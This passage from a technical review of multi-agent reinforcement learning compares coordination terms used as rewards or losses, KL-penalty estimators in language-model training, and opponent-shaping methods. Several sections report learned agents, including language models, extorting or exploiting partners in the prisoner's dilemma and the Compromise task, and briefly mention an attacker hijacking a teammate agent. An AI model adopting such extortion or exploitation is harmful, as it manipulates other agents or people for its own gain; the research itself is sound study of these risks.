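*Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) uses this in EITI, where C is how much information one agent's state and action give about the other's next state. The gradient again has two parts, and the paper proves that the part that differentiates the log-ratio is zero. Using the sampled log-ratio as a reward therefore gives the whole gradient, while a loss made from the same samples would give none of it.

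Convergent cross mapping, the measure in the 2018 proposal, raises a related problem because the program computes C from a record of the agents' movements that contains only fixed numbers. To differentiate C with respect to θ, the program would have to trace how θ affected each action and how each action moved the agents, which requires a differentiable simulator. Barton and colleagues do not explain how they would do this when C is part of the loss.

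### Evidence from language models

The best-studied case of a measure used in both the reward and the loss is a penalty for training language models. The model is rewarded for good answers and penalised for drifting from a fixed reference model, often the version from before this training. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the text so far is the state.

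There are far too many possible texts to sum over, so programs estimate the divergence from samples. If π is the trained model's probability for a token and π_ref is the reference model's, two common estimates are

$$K_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\qquad K_3=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}$$

Both have the correct average, and K3 is usually less noisy.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, showed that differentiating K1 adds noise that averages zero, so the penalty does not restrain the model. In a small test with 100 possible outputs, the divergence rose instead of falling, probably because the noise made the parameters drift.

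Differentiating K3 does restrain the model, but only by accident. The first two terms of K3, π_ref/π − 1, average to zero and serve to reduce noise. They also supply all of the average gradient, which is the gradient of the divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the trained one. Doubling these two terms would leave the estimate's average correct but double the pull towards the reference model.

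Tang and Munos also found that losses computed token by token leave out how each token affects the divergence at later tokens. This missing effect is the coordination part of the credit term in another setting. Including it reduced the divergence faster when they trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate one with 70 billion. In ordinary reward training, where the model stayed close to its reference, differentiating K3 and using the correct gradient for K1 gave similar results.

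In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested both estimates in the reward and in the loss. They trained two language models on mathematics problems, with four penalty weights from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimate | Added to | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable, with the best scores |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse |
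| K3 | Loss | Incorrect, but still pulls towards the reference | Stable, with lower scores |

At a weight of 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by an average of 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions for Qwen2.5-7B. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the gains were 16 and 4 per cent.

These results do not show that the reward is always the better place for the penalty, because K3 did far worse there than in the loss, and the two stable options used different estimates and, in effect, penalised different divergences. Shah and colleagues attribute the best results to the correct gradient. They note that adding either estimate to both the reward and the loss also gives the correct gradient, up to a constant factor, if training uses fresh samples.

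A loss can also account for later effects if the designer builds them into it. *Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a value function that includes the penalties on all later tokens, and proves that one version of its loss has the same gradient as the full objective.

An incomplete gradient can still be useful. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) trained small models to answer questions in several languages from English documents, with a loss that penalised divergence from a larger model on text the small models had written. Training on the reward alone reduced how often the models answered in the right language by up to about 27 percentage points, and this loss prevented those drops.

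### What carries over to several agents

The mathematics of the two terms and of the zero-gradient trap applies to any number of agents, because it requires only that the policies affect how often each outcome occurs. The evidence on performance applies less well to multi-agent learning, where the partner keeps learning. It comes from language-model experiments in which the reference model stays fixed and only one network learns, so it cannot show what happens when a loss changes a partner's parameters.

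A KL penalty keeps a model close to behaviour that is already reasonable, whereas a coordination term pushes agents towards higher C, which may take them far from anything useful. The correct-gradient results also depend on samples from the current policy, but TeamReg and other methods based on MADDPG learn from stored steps that older policies produced. Shah and colleagues found that none of their four combinations gave a correct gradient with old samples, although K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss still made training more stable.

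One fix for this problem works for the KL penalty but not for mutual information. Tang and Munos show that differentiating half the square of K1 gives the correct KL gradient. Their proof requires a fixed reference model, but the denominator of a mutual-information log-ratio also depends on the agents' policies. In the left-right example, maximising half the squared log-ratio would make the agent go left even more often, which lowers the mutual information.

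### Comparisons of the two routes in multi-agent learning

Eccles and colleagues made the closest multi-agent comparison. A speaker and a listener each saw a different handwritten digit. The speaker sent one of 20 messages, and both earned a point if the listener gave the sum of the digits. They tried rewarding the speaker for influencing the listener, and separately tried a loss that trained the listener to react to messages. They ran each version 50 times.

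The agents learned to communicate usefully in 88 per cent of runs with the listener's loss and in none with the speaker's reward. In a longer game, where one agent could see treasure that only the other could reach, the loss raised the share of successful runs from 28 to 64 per cent. The reward brought no significant improvement.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of using a reward rather than a loss, because the reward trained the speaker and the loss trained the listener. The loss also used a different formula for the distance between action probabilities. Eccles and colleagues point out that a speaker can influence a listener most by sending a message unrelated to the speaker's own digit. This would be true with either a reward or a loss.

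Jaques and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they compared the influence reward with a loss for predicting other agents. But influence and prediction are different measures, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using a reward rather than a loss either.

No published experiment appears to keep the measure, the task and the trained agents the same while changing only whether the measure is used as a reward or a loss. TeamReg's forecasting error would suit such a test because it can serve as either a reward or a differentiable loss. If the task reward lay in one part of the map and partners were easiest to predict in another, the two-term gradient implies that a large enough weight on the forecasting error would draw agents away from the task when the error is used as a reward, but not when it is used as a loss.

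## How a coordination term can lead one agent to exploit another

A coordination term can lead one agent to gain from another's loss only when the agents have separate rewards. When they share a reward, the term can still waste their effort. The clearest experiment is Compromise, the only task in which Roy and colleagues gave each agent its own reward.

### The Compromise task

A spring joins two agents and pulls them together when it stretches past its resting length. Each agent has its own landmark and earns 10 points for reaching it, after which the landmark moves to a random place. The agents do well by taking turns, for example by always heading for the closer landmark. But if one agent never tries to reach its landmark, the other earns the most by dragging it around and collecting points alone.

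The table shows the mean return per agent, with standard errors over 10 training runs.

| Method | Mean return per agent |
|---|---|
| DDPG | 19.1 ± 1.2 |
| MADDPG | 18.1 ± 1.1 |
| MADDPG, one network for both agents | 19.6 ± 1.5 |
| TeamReg without λ₂ | 12.9 ± 0.9 |
| TeamReg | 8.8 ± 0.9 |
| Sub-policies without a coach | 18.4 ± 1.3 |
| CoachReg | 31.1 ± 1.1 |

At 10 points per landmark, an MADDPG agent reached about 1.8 landmarks per episode, a TeamReg agent 0.9 and a CoachReg agent 3.1.

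These averages don't show how the two agents divided the points. Roy and colleagues compared the agents' separate returns in the 150 runs they had used to search for each method's best settings. TeamReg produced large gaps between the two agents' returns, unlike the baselines. All of these gaps occurred at high values of λ₂, the weight that makes an agent predictable to its partner. The search drew λ₂ at random, so this is fairly strong evidence that the weight contributed to the gaps, though a high λ₂ may not always produce one.

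Roy and colleagues describe how the domination develops and then breaks down:

1. Early in training, one agent learns to reach its landmark while the other remains docile and does not pull towards its own.
2. The first agent drags the docile one along and always goes for its own landmark. It earns much more than it would by taking turns, so it learns a policy that never compromises.
3. From time to time, the dominant agent happens to drag its partner onto the partner's landmark. The docile agent earns 10 points each time, gradually learns its goal and starts to pull in its own direction.
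4. The dominant agent has not learned to share, so its return drops sharply. The average for the pair then stays below that of the baselines.

The first two stages fit the definition of exploitation used here because the dominant agent gains by keeping its partner's return below what taking turns would give, though by the end the dominant agent has lost too.

Roy and colleagues do not explain in detail how predictability makes an agent docile. One plausible reason is that rewards are rare early in training, so the λ₂ term strongly influences what an agent does. Untrained networks output small forces and also predict small forces. An agent that keeps pulling weakly is easy to predict and easy to drag. Both agents have the same λ₂, so chance probably determines which one finds its landmark first and becomes dominant.

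Using average returns may also have hidden the problem during the search. Roy and colleagues scored each combination of settings by the best policies it produced within 15,000 episodes, then retrained the winning combination for 30,000. For TeamReg, that combination had a λ₂ of 0.56, near the top of the range. A dominant agent can keep the pair's average high as long as its partner stays docile. In the longer runs, the average did not fall until about midway through, so the search may have stopped before the damage appeared.

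TeamReg without λ₂ also scored below MADDPG. Its weight on predicting the partner was only 0.0075, so it is unclear whether the prediction term caused the lower score.

### Why CoachReg did better

Roy and colleagues report that this kind of domination did not occur with the other algorithms, but they do not explain why CoachReg did so well. Its two coordination weights were 0.65 and 0.5, so the search had not simply turned the coordination terms down. Sub-policies alone do not explain the result either, because agents with sub-policies but no coach scored about the same as MADDPG.

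The coach's objective is a likely reason. With N agents, the coach maximises

$$J^{c}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\big(J_i^{\text{coach}}+w_3\,C_i\big)$$

where J_i^coach and C_i are the return and matching terms from the agents' own objective, and w₃ is a weight. The coach therefore learns from both agents' returns. In TeamReg, by contrast, the update that makes an agent predictable includes nobody's return.

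The two methods also link the agents differently. CoachReg trains them to choose the same sub-policy, but it does not push either agent's force towards the force its partner predicts. An agent can follow a shared plan and still pull hard on its turn.

Averaging returns would not prevent exploitation in every game, because returns of 60 and 2 have the same average as 31 and 31. In Compromise, the landmarks reappear at random, so heading for the closer one gives a high total and roughly equal shares. If the total were highest when one agent earned all of it, the same objective would favour that outcome. Training the coach on only one agent's return would test whether averaging prevented exploitation in Compromise, but Roy and colleagues did not try this.

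### Influence that does not benefit the partner

Jaques and colleagues accept that influence through actions may be non-cooperative, but argue that influence through messages does not have this problem. A listener can ignore a message, and because its acting policy learns only from task reward, it should learn to respond only to messages that help it earn more reward.

To test this, they sampled 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds and measured the correlation between how often agents were influenced and how much task reward they earned. It was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, so differences in influence account for about 45 per cent of the variation in reward in Cleanup and 12 per cent in Harvest.

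The correlations fit the argument, but they do not show that messages caused the higher rewards, because an agent that has learned the game well may both earn more and use messages better. They also do not show whether listeners earned as much as they would have under mutual cooperation.

A listener can do well to heed every message and still end up exploited. Take Chicken, with the same payoffs as before: 3 each if both swerve, 0 each if both go straight, and otherwise 4 for the player who goes straight and 1 for the one who swerves. Suppose the speaker announces its move truthfully, going straight three times out of four and swerving the rest of the time. The listener's best reply is always to do the opposite:

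- When the speaker goes straight, swerving earns the listener 1 instead of 0.
- When the speaker swerves, going straight earns the listener 4 instead of 3.

On average, the listener gets 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75 and the speaker gets 3.25. Each would get 3 if both always swerved. The speaker's average influence is 0.81 bits, as in the earlier example of an agent whose partner always does the opposite. Each message contains useful information, and a listener trained only on task reward would learn to act on it. The argument from Jaques and colleagues thus rules out useless messages, but not messages that help the speaker take the larger share.

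Their argument also depends on repeated encounters, as they acknowledge. A speaker that repeatedly lies to the same listener loses its influence, but that doesn't deter a speaker that will never meet the listener again. Suppose an agent has trained with honest partners and learned that a certain symbol means "apples to the north". A newcomer could send that symbol to draw the agent away from apples in the south. If the agent had met many liars during training, it would have learned to ignore the symbol, so the danger is greatest when most speakers are honest.

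The argument is weaker still for influence through physical actions, which Jaques and colleagues used in their first and third experiments. An agent that can ignore a symbol still has to respond to another agent blocking its way. Suppose one agent blocks the only passage to an orchard. Waiting would earn the others nothing, so the task reward trains them to turn back. The blocker earns an influence reward for changing their actions and also keeps the apples.

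The group's total reward rose in those experiments, so harmful influence does not seem to have dominated, though some agents may still have ended up worse off.

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, criticise the influence reward more generally. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much a partner's action probabilities change, but not in what way. Suppose a partner cooperates half the time on average. An action that raises this to 90 per cent and an action that lowers it to 10 per cent both score 0.53 bits. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the measure is of limited use for encouraging cooperation.

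### Terms that anticipate a partner's learning

Another way to promote cooperation is to have an agent consider how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even when the other agent is not strictly an opponent. Unlike a coordination measure, a shaping term takes account of who gains, but it counts only the shaping agent's own gain.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, LOLA. An ordinary or "naive" learner treats its partner's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximises the return it expects after its partner's next learning step. With two agents, let θ₁ and θ₂ be their parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. Agent 1 assumes that its partner will take a naive step of size η, and changes its own parameters by

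$$\Delta\theta_1=\delta\,\nabla_{1}V_1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_{2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{1}\nabla_{2}V_2$$

where δ is agent 1's step size and the subscripts on ∇ show whose parameters change. The first term is the naive update. The second multiplies two quantities:

- **∇₂V₁** is how much agent 1 would gain from a change in its partner's policy.
- **∇₁∇₂V₂** is how agent 1 can alter the direction in which its partner learns.

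Suppose θ₁ is a number that sets how reliably agent 1 reciprocates its partner's cooperation, and θ₂ is how often the partner cooperates. Reciprocating lowers agent 1's immediate return, so its naive slope is −0.3. Agent 1's return rises by 2 per unit of θ₂, and each unit of θ₁ raises the partner's incentive to cooperate by 0.5. With η = 1, the second term is 2 × 0.5 = 1 and the total slope is 0.7. A LOLA agent would therefore reciprocate more, whereas a naive agent would stop reciprocating.

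Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets −1 per step if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 0, and the cooperator gets −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98, close to the −2 they would get from constant defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, and 81 per cent of them learned tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move.

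LOLA agents also cooperated in the Coin Game, where an agent earns a point for any coin it picks up, but its partner loses 2 points if the coin was the partner's colour. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. The share fell to around 60 per cent when they had to infer each other's policies from behaviour.

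When a LOLA agent played the prisoner's dilemma against a naive learner, it averaged −1.28 and the learner −1.54. Foerster and colleagues describe LOLA as "a way to exploit a naive learner", but this is a mild case. Both agents did better than the −1.99 that naive learners got against each other, and although LOLA gained more, it still did worse than the −1.04 it got by cooperating with another LOLA agent.

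LOLA assumes its partner is naive, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to the other's attempts to shape it.

This mistake can stop agents from coordinating even when neither could gain by exploiting the other. In *Coordinating Fully-Cooperative Agents Using Hierarchical Learning Anticipation*, Bighashdel, de Geus and colleagues (2023) studied a game in which two agents share a reward for choosing the same action and a reward lower by g for choosing different actions. They prove that LOLA agents can settle on different actions whenever g > 1/(4η), whereas naive learners never do.

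For example, suppose a match is worth 10 and a mismatch −10, so g is 20, and η is 0.1. The first agent initially chooses action A 70 per cent of the time, and the second 40 per cent. Under the equations from Bighashdel and colleagues, naive learners both end up choosing A. LOLA agents each keep moving towards the action they already favour, as if the other were about to switch to it, and end up choosing different actions.

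### Stronger shaping and stronger exploitation

LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, whereas M-FOS, the method presented in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022), trains an agent over many rounds of its partner's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. This is exploitation, because M-FOS earned more than it would have from mutual cooperation, while its partner earned less than it would have from mutual defection.

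*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how M-FOS exploits a learner. M-FOS first leads the learner to cooperate consistently, then switches between extortion and outright defection, and the learner's responses begin to oscillate. Extortion here is a known strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the extorter responds to its partner's moves so that cooperating is in the partner's interest but most of the benefit goes to the extorter.

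A partner that reasons better about the next move can still be exploited. In another test, M-FOS also extorted a partner that could see M-FOS's next policy and calculate the best response to it. Extortion works because the partner pursues its own interest, so a partner that does this more accurately can be easier to steer.

Shaping does not have to lead to exploitation. When M-FOS agents trained against each other, they settled into something like tit-for-tat. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites LOLA and M-FOS as examples of learning systems that rediscovered strategies from game theory.

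The same method can exploit one partner and cooperate with another. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce an agent's policy updates from the agent's own experience. The agent, DUOS, does not see its partner's policy, parameters or rewards when it plays. When DUOS played a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma, both began by cooperating in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches of 20 rounds, the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 per cent.

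Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the first match. This time the learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. Its high cooperation in the main experiment must therefore have depended on how DUOS changed its policy over time.

DUOS cooperated with a copy of itself in 99.8 per cent of the final rounds. This is weak evidence on whether self-interest alone leads to cooperation, because in training matches between copies, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of the two returns, so neither could gain at the other's expense. Against all other partners, they credited DUOS only with its own return.

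Agents that have learned to exploit can also do badly against one another. Lee and colleagues found that in Chicken, M-FOS and a related method, SHAPER, went straight and DUOS did not give way, so matches between DUOS and either of them mostly ended in crashes. M-FOS and SHAPER also had the two lowest scores when they played copies of themselves. The researchers suggest this is because both had trained only against naive learners.

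### Shaping between language models

Language models can shape one another too. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small, 2-billion-parameter models to play repeated games by outputting one word or letter per move. One model, the shaper, updated after every five episodes of 20 rounds, while its opponent updated after every episode. The shaper's prompt included a running count of earlier outcomes, which gave it information about how the opponent's behaviour changed.

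The table compares the results with those of the earlier methods. Payoffs differ between experiments, so the first two columns give the scale for each experiment.

| Method | Both cooperate | Both defect | Shaping agent | Naive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1 | −2 | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| M-FOS | −1 | −2 | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| Language-model shaper | 3 | 1 | 3.96 | 0.10 |

The language-model shaper came close to the maximum score of 4 by defecting almost constantly against an opponent that almost always cooperated. It first sharply reduced how often it cooperated, held that rate steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly lowered it further. When an ordinary learner received a count of earlier outcomes within each episode, both models learned to defect and scored 1 each.

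In the Stag Hunt, where a player gains nothing by defecting against a cooperator, the same method helped both models. Without a shaper, 90 per cent of pairs settled on the worse outcome, and the average payoff was 1.30 per model. With a shaper, both models averaged 3.96 out of 4. A term or method that works well in a game like this may therefore lead one agent to exploit another in a prisoner's dilemma, even if its design is unchanged.

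Training can produce exploitation even without shaping. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several language models with ordinary reinforcement learning, each on its own reward. The models became greedy in a disguised prisoner's dilemma and two bargaining games, despite starting out with cooperative tendencies.

Piche and colleagues then used an opponent-shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which is much cheaper than LOLA for large models. It relies on advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than the agent would have expected on average. In place of agent 1's own advantage at step t, the training uses

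$$A_t^1+\beta\gamma\,A_t^2\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A_k^1$$

where A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages, γ is the discount factor and β is a weight. The sum is positive if agent 1 has done well recently, and the added term then favours actions that help its partner. If agent 1 has done badly, the sum is negative and the term favours actions that hurt the partner.

The resulting models earned more together in all three games and resisted greedy partners. Even when Piche and colleagues froze one of these models and trained a greedy learner against it, the learner could not exploit it and moved towards cooperation. The method needs the partner's rewards only during training.

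### How exploitation can lead to cooperation

Being open to exploitation does not always harm cooperation. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that remember every round of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents played half their games against each other and half against a wide variety of fixed strategies. They learned to identify what kind of partner they had and adapt to it within a single game.

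The researchers first froze an agent that had learned to adapt to fixed strategies and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, forcing it into unfair cooperation. When the researchers then trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other into cooperating more.

The agents learned to cooperate only when they had to adapt to unknown partners. When they trained only against each other, or when the researchers told them who their partner was, they ended up defecting. Weis and colleagues conclude that the pressure to extort can lead to cooperation if both agents can extort and be extorted. If only one can adapt, or only one has learned to extort, one agent exploits the other.

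The new agent extorted the frozen agent without any change to the frozen agent's parameters. The frozen agent was vulnerable because it still adapted within the game. Freezing a language model's parameters may therefore not protect it if it adjusts to its partner during a conversation.

### When the regularised agent is the one exploited

A term that may lead an agent to exploit its partner can also make that agent easier to exploit. In Compromise, every TeamReg agent had a term that made it predictable, and in the runs with large gaps, one of them did worse because of it. Roy and colleagues conclude that being predictable to an opponent may not be in an agent's interest.

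Rewarding an agent for generosity carries a similar risk. When Garcia Segura and colleagues rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cooperated and its opponent defected. The sum is 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so the shaper always gains 2 by cooperating. The opponent's reward is still only its own payoff, so it always gains 1 by defecting. Under the original payoffs, the shaper gets 0 and its opponent gets 4.

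In a second version, Garcia Segura and colleagues raised only the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation, from 3 to 6. Defecting against a cooperator still earned 4, and cooperating with a defector still earned 0. The shaper now gained from cooperating only when its opponent also cooperated, and all runs ended in mutual cooperation. The opponent averaged 2.86, close to its mutual-cooperation payoff of 3. The difference between the two versions suggests that the danger comes from rewarding an agent for cooperating whatever its partner does, rather than from rewarding cooperation as such.

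Zhou and colleagues make the same point about agents trained to improve the group's return or fairness. Such agents may avoid harming others, but they cannot control purely selfish partners, so their success depends on whether their partners cooperate.

Piche and colleagues found a similar weakness in OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-120B. When they paired it, at low reasoning effort, with greedy agents they had trained, it was too cooperative and the agents exploited it. General training, rather than a coordination term, had made the model cooperative, but a term that encouraged unconditional cooperation could make an agent exploitable in the same way.

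Roy and colleagues warn that an attacker might also influence an agent by taking control of its teammate or substituting a fake one. They did not test such an attack, but their chain game shows how it could work. In the game, a vehicle moves only when both agents choose the same direction. If the second agent always steers towards the goal, an attacker who controls the first can stop the vehicle but cannot send it the wrong way. If the second agent has instead learned to match the first agent's choices, the attacker can drive the vehicle in any direction.

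## Setting a required level of coordination

A coordination weight sets how much coordination counts relative to task reward, and training determines how much coordination results. With a coordination threshold, the designer instead chooses the level of C that the agents must reach, and the incentive has to be strong enough to get them there.

Barton and colleagues proposed varying a threshold on a coordination measure in their predator-prey experiment, and made two predictions about its extremes. They did not say how the threshold would be enforced, and no published experiment appears to have varied such a threshold. The evidence on their predictions therefore comes from worked examples, experiments with related measures, and research on learning under constraints.

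### Three ways to enforce a threshold

The simplest way is a penalty that stops at the threshold κ. Agent i maximises

$$J_i-\lambda\,\max(0,\;\kappa-C)$$

Below κ, each extra unit of C is worth λ, just as with an ordinary weight. At κ this incentive stops, and agents coordinate further only if the task rewards it.

A designer who wants an exact level can penalise agents for missing κ on either side:

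$$J_i-\lambda\,|C-\kappa|$$

Above κ, agents now lose λ for each extra unit of coordination.

Both penalties work only if λ is large enough to outweigh the task reward. A designer can avoid choosing λ by stating the requirement as a constraint, C ≥ κ, and letting the program adjust the weight during training. This adjustable weight is a Lagrange multiplier, written μ here. The agent maximises J_i + μ(C − κ), and after each round of training the program updates the multiplier with a step size η:

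$$\mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\mu+\eta\,(\kappa-C)\big)$$

The multiplier rises while C is too low and falls while C is too high, but it never drops below zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier a "learned price of constraint violation".

In the earlier example, an agent either stays near its partner (C = 1, task reward = 0) or works alone (C = 0, task reward = 1). Adding C to the reward with a fixed weight cannot reliably make the agent spend 30 per cent of its time near its partner, but setting a threshold of κ = 0.3 on C can.

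The table shows how much time the agent would spend near its partner, with λ = 2 for the weight and the two penalties. The last column reverses the task rewards, so staying near the partner earns 1 and working alone earns 0.

| Incentive | Task rewards working alone | Task rewards staying near |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty that stops at κ | 30% | 100% |
| Penalty on either side of κ | 30% | 30% |
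| Constraint with a multiplier | 30%, once μ settles at 1 | 100%, with μ at 0 |

If λ were 0.5, neither penalty would have any effect in the first column, because the agent would gain more by working alone than it would lose to the penalty.

Barton and colleagues wrote that agents should coordinate "up to this threshold". This wording most naturally fits a penalty that stops at κ, but it does not rule out the others.

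### The two predictions in the prisoner's dilemma

Barton and colleagues predicted that a minimal threshold would produce agents that do well at a partner's expense, and that a maximal one would probably produce actions that oscillate regardless of the task. The repeated prisoner's dilemma used earlier to compare measures is a simple test of these predictions, with C as the mutual information between the players' actions.

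Suppose the players always choose opposite actions, with player 1 defecting on some share of the steps and player 2 defecting on the rest. The table shows the largest share that each threshold allows.

| Threshold κ (bits) | Share of steps on which player 1 defects | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Constant mutual cooperation allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 89% | 4.45 | 0.55 | No |
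| 0.81 | 75% | 3.75 | 1.25 | No |
| 0.97 | 60% | 3 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | No |

Mutual information is never negative, so every pattern of play meets a threshold of 0, and setting that threshold is the same as having no coordination term. A selfish learner then earns 5 against a partner that keeps cooperating, and the partner gets 0, as the first prediction suggests. But a partner that is also learning would probably start to defect, leaving both players with 1. The naive learners that Foerster and colleagues trained in a similar game ended up close to constant mutual defection. At this threshold, whether one agent exploits the other therefore depends on the game and on how the partner learns.

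At κ = 1 bit, each player must cooperate on exactly half the steps, so both have to keep switching actions. This partly fits the second prediction, but the players need not ignore the task, because they can still choose between taking turns, which earns each player 2.5, and always matching, which earns each player 2. Taking turns earns each player a sixth less than mutual cooperation would. Both patterns give the players equal payoffs, so the highest threshold rules out exploitation.

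Barton and colleagues guessed that effective coordination lies between the extremes. In this game, intermediate thresholds rule out constant cooperation but still allow exploitation. At a threshold of 0.81 bits, player 1 can take three times as much as player 2.

No threshold on this measure selects mutual cooperation. Constant cooperation has zero mutual information, so any threshold above 0 excludes it, and a threshold of 0 allows all behaviour. Penalising any deviation from 0 would not help, because constant defection and permanent exploitation also score 0.

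### Limits of the example

The prisoner's dilemma is an unusually hard case for a threshold because its best joint behaviour never changes. In a predator-prey task, good predators have to keep moving as the prey moves, so their actions could depend on each other while they do the task well. A high threshold might then exclude much less of the good behaviour.

The measure also differs from the one in the proposal. Convergent cross mapping uses the correlation between estimated and true values, which is undefined if a player's actions never vary, so a program would need a special rule to score constant cooperation.

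The example also treats each step as an independent sample and assumes that the players can link their actions, for instance through a shared signal or a memory of past moves. With a measure that accounts for enough history, a fixed cycle of turns would score 0 and fail the threshold too.

### Evidence on the first prediction

In the Compromise task from Roy and colleagues, one agent came to dominate the other only when the weight on being predictable was high. Agents with no coordination term, equivalent to a threshold of 0, earned similar amounts. This is the opposite of what the first prediction would suggest.

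The experiment shows that raising the pressure to coordinate can create exploitation in a task where agents without that pressure share the rewards fairly evenly. This does not refute the prediction, because the experiment varied a weight rather than a threshold and measured predictability rather than causal influence.

The prediction also depends on how the designer assigns rewards. Barton and colleagues wrote that predators would score points for touching the prey, but did not say whether the predators would share those points. If they did, as in the earlier pursuit study, no predator could gain at another's expense at any threshold.

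### The closest experiment

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, required a team to have a set level of diversity and varied that level. They measured diversity as the average distance between the agents' action distributions given the same observation, which is zero if all the agents act identically.

Their method, DiCo, builds the requirement into the policies instead of adding a term to the objective. Each agent's policy is the sum of a part that all the agents share and a part of its own:

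$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_{\text{shared}}(o)+\frac{D_{\text{required}}}{D_{\text{current}}}\,\pi_{\text{own},i}(o)$$

D_current is the diversity of the agents' own parts before scaling. If it is 2 and the designer requires 6, the program multiplies each agent's own part by 3. The designer does not need to choose a weight, and the objective remains the task reward. The same method can set a minimum or a maximum by rescaling only when diversity is outside the permitted range.

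In one task, two agents had to reach different goals. When the required diversity was zero, both settled midway between the goals. Reward rose as the required diversity increased.

The most relevant task is a pursuit game in which two agents share a reward for touching a third. With no required level of diversity, the pursuers reached about 0.3 and simply ran at their target. Setting the level to 0.3 gave the same reward, but setting it to 0.6 almost doubled the reward. At 0.6, the pursuers learned to spread out, cut off escape routes and close in from two sides. In another task, training improved when agents were required to be less diverse than they became on their own.

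These results show that requiring a certain level of a behavioural measure can improve a team's performance, and that the best level depends on the task. Bettini and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs some advance knowledge of the task.

However, diversity differs from coordination. Two agents that always move in different directions are diverse even if neither responds to the other, and two that copy each other's moves may have identical policies and so score zero for diversity. The pursuers also shared a reward, so the pursuit game cannot show whether a required level would lead one to exploit the other.

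### Three different things called oscillation

The second prediction is about oscillations between agents' actions. Two other processes can look similar in a graph of training results but have different causes and remedies.

| What oscillates | When | Does it stop if learning stops? | Does it stop if the multiplier is fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' actions | From step to step within an episode | No | Not necessarily |
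| The multiplier and C | Over many training updates | Yes | Yes |
| The agents' policies | Over many training updates | Yes | Not necessarily |

The designer may want agents to alternate their actions. When two players take turns in the prisoner's dilemma, their actions oscillate at every step, but their policies can stay the same. To test the prediction, an experimenter would have to switch learning off, record the agents' actions, and check whether the actions oscillate and whether the agents still do the task.

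### Why the multiplier overshoots

In the example of the agent that stays near its partner or works alone, the multiplier should settle at 1, where the agent gains nothing by changing how it divides its time. Let x be the share of time it spends near its partner minus κ, and let m be the multiplier minus 1. Apart from a constant, the agent's objective is then mx. If the agent and the multiplier update at the same time with step size η, and neither reaches a limit, then

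$$x_{\text{new}}=x+\eta m,\qquad m_{\text{new}}=m-\eta x$$

If the agent spends too little time near its partner, the multiplier keeps rising until the agent reaches κ. The multiplier is then at its highest, although the extra incentive is no longer needed, so the agent overshoots and the multiplier starts to fall. By the time the agent is back at κ, the multiplier is too low, and the agent undershoots.

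Squaring the two updates and adding them shows that each swing is larger than the last:

$$x_{\text{new}}^2+m_{\text{new}}^2=(1+\eta^2)\,(x^2+m^2)$$

The distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) at every update. At η = 0.1, this is only about 0.5 per cent per update, but a full cycle takes about 63 updates, and the swings grow by about 37 per cent in that time. If the agent starts 0.1 away from a threshold of 0.3, with the multiplier at 1, the distance triples to 0.3 in about 220 updates, which is enough for the agent to stop visiting its partner altogether at the low points.

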